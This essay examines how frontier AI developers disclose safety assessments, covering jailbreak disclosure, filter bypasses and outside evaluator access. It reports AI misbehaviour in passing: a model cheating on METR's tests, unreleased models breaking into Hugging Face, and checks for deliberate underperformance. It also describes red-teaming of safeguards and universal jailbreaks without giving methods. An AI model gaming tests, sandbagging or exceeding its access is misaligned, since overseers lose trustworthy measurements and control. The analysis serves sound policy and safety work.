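OpenAI's loss record gives the industry a good example. It covers about three years in which the company's pretraining improved slowly, and OpenAI published it after the improvement had become dramatic. If a law had forced OpenAI to publish the same figures in mid-2025, competitors would have seen that its pretraining was stuck and that its gains were coming from elsewhere, while they could still use the information. gw says OpenAI's trouble was basically common knowledge, so publishing the figures might have done OpenAI little harm. Still, an official figure is more useful than a rumor to a company deciding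 how to spend its research budget.

OpenAI also had a particular reason to disclose the figures. Pachocki wrote that the concern about competitors was "outweighed by the urgency" of shared safety measures, and used the figures to propose industry-wide limits on development. A company might disclose such figures once to win a policy argument but object to doing so every quarter.

One advantage of a law for the companies it covers is that their rivals have to publish too. A developer that publishes alone gives its rivals information and may get nothing back. In this case Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve after 12 days, writing that labs rarely share such data. Under a common rule, OpenAI wouldn't have had to rely on a voluntary reply. The company in the lead would probably still give up more than it received, because its rivals have more to learn from it.

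### Why not wait until release?

Some of the harm an assessment is meant to warn about can happen before a model is launched. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, so the second may be well advanced by the time the public reads about the first. SB 53 would originally have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use, but legislators changed the requirement to confidential summaries for a state office.

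Waiting can also mislead outsiders about the trend. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could believe Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then continued at its old pace. Adding the internal models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That increase is small compared with METR's uncertainty, but the difference between one jump and a lasting acceleration matters a lot to anyone planning for next year.

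According to Belfield, cybersecurity agencies and the police could use the extra time to prepare for misuse, and testing institutes could keep staff free for the weeks when they will need to examine the model. Governments that first hear about a powerful model from a company's blog post may react too late, or overreact.

A confidential notice to the government would serve most of these purposes and keep launch dates from competitors. Belfield notes that companies may raise competition concerns if they share sensitive commercial information privately with selected rivals, but shouldn't if they give it to a government or publish it. The Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks can include other developers, so they are a poor place to share launch plans.

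Confidential notice alone isn't enough, though, because schools, hospitals and retraining services also need time to prepare, and officials can't warn them all about a model without the news getting out.

Confidentiality also slows the science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden. An official with a confidential score would face the same difficulty, because the people best able to interpret it may work outside the government. Brinsa reports that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR had weeks of access and interviews with Anthropic's researchers, which few government offices could match.

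Lawmakers can't count on receiving the details either. Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain METR's full report and backed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

A reasonable rule would require a company to give the government a model's exact score and expected launch date once most of the company's staff can use the model. The company would tell the public within a few weeks if the model had crossed a threshold or come close, and publish the exact score at launch or after six months, whichever came first. It could leave its training compute and methods out of both public statements. Rivals would learn early that the company had a model near a dangerous capability level, and might hurry as a result. OpenAI accepted that risk when it announced that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

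## Do published details of safeguards help attackers?

A developer that reports a score close to a threshold will often add that its safeguards make the model safe to release. Readers can check that claim only if the developer describes the safeguards. Most of this information gives attackers very little help, although the Business Software Alliance warned California's legislators that publishing it risked giving bad actors a roadmap. The main exception is information about a specific weakness that nobody has fixed, and weaknesses in AI models can be much harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software.

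### Five kinds of detail

| Detail | What an attacker gains | What other readers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Almost nothing, unless it works out of sight | Whether the model has any protection |
| What it should stop | A little time | A standard for judging failures |
| How well it did in tests | A hint about which model to try | Evidence for or against the safety claim |
| How it works | Little from an outline, a lot from a copy | A chance to spot gaps in the design |
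| Its known weaknesses | Possibly a working method | A chance to fix the problem or prepare for it |

Attackers learn that a filter exists the first time it blocks them. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and a less capable model takes over, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Secrecy is more useful for safeguards that attackers never see, such as software that reviews conversations afterward. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) examines when publishing security information helps defenders. Surveillance is one of the cases where secrecy helps them a great deal, according to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Anthropic still disclosed that it monitors Fable 5 and keeps customers' data for 30 days, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend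 access to Fable 5*. This disclosure may deter some attackers, and it doesn't tell them what the monitors look for.

In July 2026 Anthropic also published dozens of examples of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filters should and shouldn't block. They should always block ransomware, for example. They also block requests to write software exploits, at least until Anthropic can better confirm that a customer is a legitimate security professional. They should let people fix known flaws in their own code, though they sometimes block harmless requests by mistake. An attacker could have learned much of this by trying the model.

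The list is more useful to everyone else. Security staff can see whether the model will help with their work, and researchers can tell a failure from intended behavior. A developer that never says what a filter is for can dismiss almost any failure as something the filter wasn't supposed to catch.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. Users then only have to protect the key, a short piece of secret information that they can replace if it leaks. Claude Shannon later made the same point by assuming that the enemy knows the system.

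Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can help, because an attacker first has to work out how the system operates. But they object to relying on secrecy, because unpublished flaws still exist, and a company that trusts secrecy may stop looking for them while outsiders can't look at all. The US standards agency NIST therefore requires candidates for new encryption standards to have fully public designs, and invites experts everywhere to attack them. Hall and colleagues don't conclude that companies should publish every detail of every system.

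Machine learning researchers have adopted part of this thinking. *WaveFake* (2021) mentions the advice to test a defense against attackers who know how it works and try to get past it. A developer can follow that advice without publishing the design by giving a test team full access and reporting the results. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute deep, non-public access to the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses, which led to fixes, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

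Kerckhoffs's principle is a weaker guide to what a developer should publish about an AI filter than about a cipher, because a filter has no key. If a cipher's key leaks, its users choose a new one and are as safe as before. A filter's protection comes from what it learned in training, so if somebody stole a copy, the developer would have to train another, which might well share many of the same blind spots. Cryptographers can also state fairly precisely what their systems guarantee, whereas nobody can list every way of phrasing a dangerous request.

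Attackers can also try a filter repeatedly. As Shostack + Friends explain, Swire's model has a variable for how much attackers learn from each attempt. With an AI filter, attackers usually learn something immediately because they can see whether it blocked the request.

Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is just under 10%. Publishing the 1% figure doesn't change either number, but publishing the filter itself would, because the attacker could then practice on a copy without the company seeing the attempts.

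*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends "open design and closed exploit details", which is a good compromise. Developers would publish the general design, the test methods and the main hazards. They would use only trusted channels to share attack prompts, exact filter settings and any instructions for bypassing the filters.

Anthropic roughly follows this line in its account of Fable 5. It says that it deliberately makes the filters block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model. A diagram shows the idea but omits the filter's exact setting, which would add little to what readers can already see about the trade-off between safety and convenience. Anthropic even publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and doesn't treat getting a model to reveal them as a cybersecurity risk.

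Test prompts need more care because, like other test questions, they lose their value once developers train on them. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security for a measure that becomes less useful when published.

### Coordinated disclosure

Under full disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw publishes everything immediately, and attackers may use the flaw before anyone can fix it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately and publishes after a delay. Publication informs everyone affected by the flaw and helps other designers avoid repeating it. *WaveFake* describes a version of coordinated disclosure with a hard deadline of 90 days, which keeps a company from ignoring a report indefinitely.

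Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of flaws that affect many companies' products, arranged fixes among the companies and published advisories afterward. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls for a similar clearinghouse for AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's private tier is the equivalent for weaknesses found in biological assessments. The details stay there until the developer fixes the weakness or a preset time, such as 12 months, passes. Until then, trusted networks may learn that a model has a weakness, but not which model or how to exploit it.

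A one-year delay may be reasonable for biology, where a mistake could do great harm. But the Forum merely permits wider sharing after that, whereas a hard deadline would require it. A developer that did nothing for 12 months would face no automatic consequence.

The Forum also seems too cautious about disclosing only that an unnamed model has a weakness. The UK AI Security Institute has publicly reported that every system it tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass and that protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). That information might be useful to a legislator, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it.

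A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. If the finder publishes the method after one company fixes its model, attackers can use it against the others. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that organizations don't pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact each affected company. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, eight coordinate with other organizations and nine allow public disclosure. Their open-source form can send one report to several recipients. When companies share a weakness, publication should wait until all of them have had a fair chance to respond.

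### When there is no fix

Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines, but a filter has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look much the same, so making it stricter tends to inconvenience honest customers.

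The Fable 5 case shows that developers can fix a safeguard quickly, but that the fix can have drawbacks. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, and on June 12, 2026, three days after its launch, the US government imposed export controls on it. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

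Companies and researchers disagree about how often fixes are feasible. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security because its weaknesses are so hard to fix. The comparison to biosecurity could be right for some jailbreaks and the comparison to computer security for others.

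Publishing a jailbreak method after 12 months makes little sense if no fix exists, because the method may help an attacker as much then as on the first day. Publishing an unfixed software flaw at least lets customers switch off the faulty product, but many of the people at risk from a jailbroken model aren't its customers and can't switch it off.

The deadline should still have some effect. When it passes, the developer could announce that a serious weakness remains open, how long it has known about it and what it has done to limit the danger, such as offering the dangerous ability only to customers it has checked. Anthropic already does something like this with Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, so only selected organizations can use it. The announcement would give governments a reason to ask whether the protection was good enough, without giving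 attackers the method.

The developer could also publish a severity rating. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and combines four factors:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how easily somebody can turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain it

Raters can raise the result if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

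On the last factor, a technique that is already public scores the maximum, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero. Under Anthropic's scoring, publishing a method therefore makes a jailbreak more serious, but publishing its rating does so only if the rating encourages more people to search for it.

None of this helps much with models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix copies people already have. Jailbreaks that researchers develop on these models sometimes work on other companies' models too, so even an old weakness in an old model may need to stay private.

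### Results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, make the best case for publishing safeguard results. They want developers to report results both with and without safeguards, because the same result in one test can call for very different decisions depending on the result of the other.

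If a model lacks dangerous abilities, weak safeguards may do no harm yet, but the developer should improve them before it builds a stronger model. If the model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, the developer might sell access through its own servers, but it shouldn't let people download the model and has to guard the weights carefully.

A review of developers' reports in early 2025 found that few covered models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI compared the two versions of its o1 model in detail. Google reported dangerous capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but didn't say how often those versions still refused. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model had no safety evaluation at all.

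The case study covered four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. The questions are indirect enough that ordinary models almost never refuse them.

To test the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, more like those a person seeking a chemical weapon might make. They kept only the 39 requests that a separate AI filter rated unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model had complied.

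| Model | Correct answers on multiple-choice questions | Unsafe requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

If a regulator considered any score above 60% on the chemistry questions too dangerous, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before release. OpenAI might still be able to sell access to o1, but would have to protect it against theft and tampering. The other two models might even be safe for people to download. If the limit were 80%, all four might be acceptable, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a reason for concern about OpenAI's next model.

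The figures are rough because the study used only 39 requests. At that size, a compliance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The researchers made the requests openly, without trying to get past the safeguards, so the low rates don't show how the models would respond to a determined attacker. Bowen and colleagues present the study as an illustration, not a verdict on the four models.

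Bowen and colleagues reported that GPT-4o and o1 did about equally well on the chemistry questions but differed greatly in how often they refused. A report with only one kind of result would have hidden that difference. They also named the model with the weakest refusals, although an attacker could have found this weakness by asking the model a few questions.

Bowen and colleagues argue that results on both a model's abilities and its refusals help people plan for stronger models and for safeguard failures. They are replying to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model lacks the ability or that it reliably refuses. A version without safeguards would be very valuable to a thief, which is a reason to guard it closely, but publishing its score doesn't make it easier to steal.

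They suggest that developers at least publish whether a model crossed specified thresholds. Developers would give the details to a government institute, which would write a public summary. For safeguards, even a summary should include how hard the testers tried to break them. A refusal rate from an afternoon of direct requests is much weaker evidence that safeguards work than the same rate after months of expert attacks.

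### What developers have published

Anthropic published some of this information about Fable 5. It said its own staff, private testing organizations, and the US and UK governments had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Anthropic also predicted somebody would probably find one eventually. Readers would learn more from knowing how the hours were divided between staff and outsiders, and how much access each group had.

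OpenAI and Anthropic have both published lessons from their voluntary work with the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI also described two weaknesses that the US government's testing center found in ChatGPT Agent, and said it had fixed them within one business day. Publishing the time to a fix is good practice because it shows how quickly a company responds and gives attackers nothing they can use once the fix is in place.

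Much less becomes public from the companies' bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Participants need the company's approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose weaknesses outside the program without the company's consent, even after they are resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They also say it is unclear whether a participant may warn another company that has the same weakness.

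Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open, though it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Stricter rules make some sense for biology, because a published method could do more damage and defenders would need longer to prepare. That is a reason to keep prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't explain why nobody may say, after a fix, that the weakness existed.

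Many companies don't invite these reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting security flaws, and that only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

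Large bounties don't necessarily cover jailbreaks either. OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but that was for its general security program.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre welcomed bounties for finding weaknesses in safeguards. They warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that a bounty doesn't make a model safe by itself. They also left open how public such programs should be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

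Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal seems sensible. Companies would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. A clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks people reported for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

### Has publication caused any harm?

Nobody appears to have traced an attack to something a developer published about its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks and that Russian cybercriminals have used them, but don't link either case to a model report.

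Published methods are more worrying. One of the two authors took part in research that used publicly available techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Attackers can therefore find far more useful material there than in a table of refusal rates.

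The clearest harm from disclosing a weakness in Fable 5 was to Anthropic. After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because it couldn't quickly tell which were foreign nationals. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to disclose their weaknesses, but more public information about how serious the jailbreak was might have made an overreaction less likely.

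The lack of a known attack is only mildly reassuring, because harm from published details would be hard to trace. Developers could find better evidence in their own logs by comparing how many attempts were made to get past a safeguard, and how many succeeded, in the weeks before and after they described it publicly.

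## Can readers trust an assessment with parts missing?

Readers can rely on an incomplete assessment if they know what the developer left out and someone independent has read the missing parts. The developer's assurance isn't enough, since the developer benefits from a reassuring conclusion. But in the model reports that outsiders graded in 2025, most of what readers lacked was information the developers hadn't mentioned withholding, so redactions weren't the main weakness.

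### What the 2025 reports left out

A critic who reviewed the leading developers' reports in mid-2025 concluded that they mostly didn't support the companies' safety claims. Usually the reports didn't explain how the scores led to the conclusion. OpenAI, for example, reported four biology tests for its o3 model. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test would soon stop being useful, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 just below its threshold for high risk, without explaining why or what result would have put it above.

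Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet "consistently or completely" help with the key steps toward a weapon. It gave the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic gave scores for one of its two main kinds of hacking test. For the other, which used three simulated networks, it wrote only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an older model, which had already passed two of the three. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks but published no results. These companies may have had good evidence for their conclusions, but readers couldn't tell whether they did.

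The most careful grading of such reports comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard, which they had all helped write. For most tests, two of them graded independently and the group then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object. The reports came out before STREAM did, so a low grade doesn't mean a company broke a promise.

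For its version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Yet for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had given at least a partial answer somewhere. A developer could therefore have made its report much better by including the kinds of detail its competitors had published, and it would have struggled to argue that those kinds of detail were too sensitive to publish.

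No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would overturn the conclusion. There are good reasons to withhold parts of the first two, but it's hard to think of a good reason to withhold the last.

Reed and colleagues also show how much an omission can change readers' understanding of the results. When they added published scores from human experts to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison is biased in the model's favor. Leaving out the expert scores did not keep any information secret, because they were already public.

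In the o3 report, OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on an easier version of the virology test. On the version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. The test's makers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

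Some assessments leave out whole subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological risks but included no internal or external evaluations of chemical risk. Someone skimming a report for "chemical and biological risks" could easily miss this gap.

### Reports from late 2026

Anthropic now publishes a system card for each model and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models as a group. In a pilot version of these reports, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit didn't justify. The commercial test resembles one the EU's drafters dropped from their final Code. A later report marks an entire appendix as redacted in its contents list, so readers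 at least know that the appendix exists.

The company's policy now requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to a news item on Webull. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says one redaction was also meant to keep details out of search indexes and training data. The case for protecting test questions is similar.

Anthropic also redacted an incident from the August report and had its model Claude check whether the company had removed too much, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic trained Claude, so Claude's opinion isn't very independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of these reports but hadn't asked for one.

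The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, has a subtler problem. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The main reason the card's summary gives for the second judgment is that the model shares several weaknesses with an earlier model, which limit its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise".

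That phrase comes from a new definition. The Next Web reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people concerned, and that Anthropic changed it to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such people significant help, so under the old wording the same evidence might well have put Opus 5.5 over the threshold. Anthropic disclosed the change in a separate section of its *Risk Report* (2026), but someone who read only the conclusion about Opus 5.5 wouldn't know how much depended on it.

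In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that scores on its tests of prohibited content generally aren't comparable with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It partly solved this by listing older models' scores alongside the new ones. Reports on dangerous capability tests need to do the same, or readers can't tell whether a higher score means a more capable model or an easier test.

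OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes elicitation in more detail for some tests than for others. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI withheld the missing details deliberately, thought them unimportant or forgot them.

### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller might reveal even mediocre news when no law requires it. Their argument assumes that the seller knows the quality of its product, that it can stay silent but can't lie, and that buyers know it has this information.

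Suppose each developer privately rates its model's danger from 0 to 100, and every rating is equally likely. If readers assume that a developer that doesn't publish its rating has the average one, 50, then every developer below 50 will publish to avoid looking worse than it is. The remaining silent developers average 75, so those between 50 and 75 gain by publishing too. That raises the silent group's average to 87.5, and the process continues until only a developer with a rating of 100 has nothing to gain by publishing.

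If this worked for AI, disclosure laws would hardly be necessary. SB 53 partly meets the argument's conditions by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the argument fails if readers don't know whether there is anything to disclose.

Suppose readers think there is a one in four chance that a developer never ran the test. Developers with danger ratings above about 67 can then conceal them by staying silent, because readers can't tell them apart from developers that have no rating. A quarter of all developers have no rating, and their models would average 50 if tested. Another quarter are withholding ratings above 67, which average about 83. Readers should therefore assume a rating of about 67 for any silent developer, which makes one with a rating of 90 look much safer than it is.

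Readers of real assessments often face this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic disclosed three security incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. Rep. Casar's office (2026) then published a follow-up letter asking which models, periods and kinds of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm there were no other incidents. Nobody outside the company could have answered these questions from the three incidents it described.

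The argument also fails if developers can have a good reason to stay silent. Suppose publishing would expose trade secrets, and that this would hurt each developer as much as having readers think its model 10 points more dangerous. Developers with ratings above 80 will then stay silent. Readers will assume that these developers average 90, so one at 85 would gain only 5 points by publishing, less than the 10 points of harm from exposing its secrets. Readers can't tell whether a silent developer is mainly protecting a secret or hiding a bad score. The problem is worse with information hazards, because developers can have the best reasons for keeping the most dangerous results secret.

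Companies sometimes publish bad news. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a missing filter for eleven months, and lowered its assessment of its past protection against known weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much the company revealed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't check that presumption from the report alone.

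A developer can remove doubt about what is missing by publishing a list of every test it ran, including those whose results it withholds. The list needs only a few words per test, and an unusually sensitive test could have a vague name. To remove doubt about its reasons for secrecy, the developer needs someone else to read what it withheld.

### How an attestation works

A useful attestation would take five steps:

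1. The developer writes the full assessment, marks each passage it wants to withhold and gives a reason.
2. An outside evaluator reads the unredacted version, along with enough of the underlying records to check it.
3. For each withheld passage, the evaluator considers whether the reason is sound, whether a smaller redaction would do, and whether the passage supports the published conclusion.
4. The evaluator writes a statement of what it saw, what it concluded and what it couldn't check.
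5. The developer publishes the statement unchanged, and the evaluator keeps the right to publish it separately.

An evaluator could skip the third step and still truthfully write that it had "reviewed the full report". Readers would then know that the withheld text exists, but not whether it is dangerous or supports the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent this by giving a developer credit for a withheld detail only if the developer confirms that it shared that specific detail with an outside party, and that party's statement is relevant to the detail.

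Anthropic has come fairly close to this procedure. For the 2025 pilot, it showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. For the February 2026 Risk Report, METR read five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions drew on private evidence, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

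Reviewers also have to update an attestation when the document changes. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, expected Anthropic to revise the public report as well, and promised another review if unexpected changes materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could keep citing an endorsement of text it had since rewritten.

Developers can also give assurances to evaluators. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. This helps an evaluator with little time, but the developer is still vouching for itself.

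### How much must an evaluator see?

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level includes what the previous one offers.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions without refusals, switch filters on and off, and read its reasoning | The system prompt, which dangerous topics the training data included, how safeguards work and perform, and brief assertions about internal tests |
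| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data, change how it chooses words, and see the probabilities it gives them | Detailed test methods and the settings of the released product |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings, and test the filters separately | Full internal reports and transcripts, scaffold design and the makeup of the training data |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. At AL1 they could find obvious problems, but a low score might mean only that they hadn't found the right prompt. Fine-tuning at AL2 would give them a better chance of finding hidden abilities. At AL3 they could look for signs inside the model that it was deliberately underperforming, and check the developer's transcripts to see whether a failed test had been run properly.

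Charnock and colleagues think the levels match the EU Code's three standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, though they admit the Code is open to interpretation. They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach. At the time, no outside evaluator appeared to have had AL3 access to the inside of a model whose weights weren't public.

These levels mainly concern evaluators who test the model themselves. Somebody attesting to a redacted report has to see the full internal reports and transcripts, which belong to AL3, but may need no more than ordinary access to the model. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels in this way. Doing so would also avoid the worst security risks, because the risk of theft comes mostly from access to the model's internal workings.

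METR's review of part of the August 2026 Risk Report had a narrower basis than any of these levels. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. A review like that can show whether the full text supports the conclusion, but not whether the text is accurate.

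### Independence, confidentiality and leaks

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this and said that Anthropic redacted nothing. They also said that they made minor edits after its feedback and that no conclusion changed during the publication review. They expected future work to have different terms. Every attestation should include a statement like this, since it takes only a paragraph and reveals no sensitive information.

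But a veto can distort the record even if nobody ever sees a company use it. The public can read only the reviews that weren't vetoed, and a vetoed review might leave no trace, like a test that nobody knows about. Evaluators may also soften their wording to avoid a veto. A developer could reduce the problem by announcing each review when it begins. Naming the testers at launch also helps, because readers can then ask to see the results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a company called Frontier Design as testers.

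Evaluators also depend on developers for access, so they have a reason to be polite. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the testers thank OpenAI for the opportunity and look forward to more such work. SecureBio still published an unflattering result, that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems on that test refuse more than 90%.

METR was similarly blunt about its own tests of the same model. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that the model cheated so often that its score depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated, and that METR didn't consider any of the numbers "a robust measurement". Evaluators have to be free to report that they couldn't measure something, because otherwise a developer might present an inconclusive test as a clean result.

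The usual objection is that each new reader adds a risk of leaks. An evaluator might lose a file or be hacked, and one with a version of the model that never refuses could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and list ways to limit them, such as keeping the model on the developer's servers, recording which files each person opens, and giving evaluators only what their task requires.

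The extra risk also depends on how many people can already read the material. Anthropic made the redacted text of its 2025 pilot available to its technical employees generally. When that many employees can read a passage, letting a few vetted outsiders read it adds very little risk. The argument from extra risk is much stronger for material that only a handful of employees can see, such as a working attack. One government specialist reading it on the company's premises may be enough.

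### An invented assessment, line by line

In this example, the developer of an imaginary model, Larch 3, wants to know whether the model could give a beginner expert help with laboratory work on a known virus. In the table, "attested" means the public can't see the line, but an outside evaluator has read it and published its conclusions. "Private" means the evaluator hasn't read the line either, although the report discloses that it exists.

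| Line in the full assessment | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is a small group of beginners for whom laboratory skill is the main obstacle | Public | Readers need it to judge the test, and it names no pathogen |
| The full scenario has nine steps, with notes on where such groups usually fail | Attested | It would save an attacker planning |
| The test covers four of the nine steps | Public | It shows how much the test leaves out |
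| The test has 60 open-ended questions, graded by two virologists | Public | It helps nobody cheat or build a weapon |
| The graders' names | Private | They could face harassment, and their qualifications are enough |
| One redacted question, drawn at random, and a harmless one with its answer | Public | Biologists can judge the style and the grading |
| The other 59 questions and the answer key | Attested | They are partly dangerous, and publishing them would spoil the test |
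| The testers used a version without refusals, a public scaffold, web search, five attempts and two million tokens per attempt | Public | A low score would mean little without these facts |
| The code of a second, private scaffold | Private | Competitors could copy it, and the public scaffold gives readers a score they can interpret |
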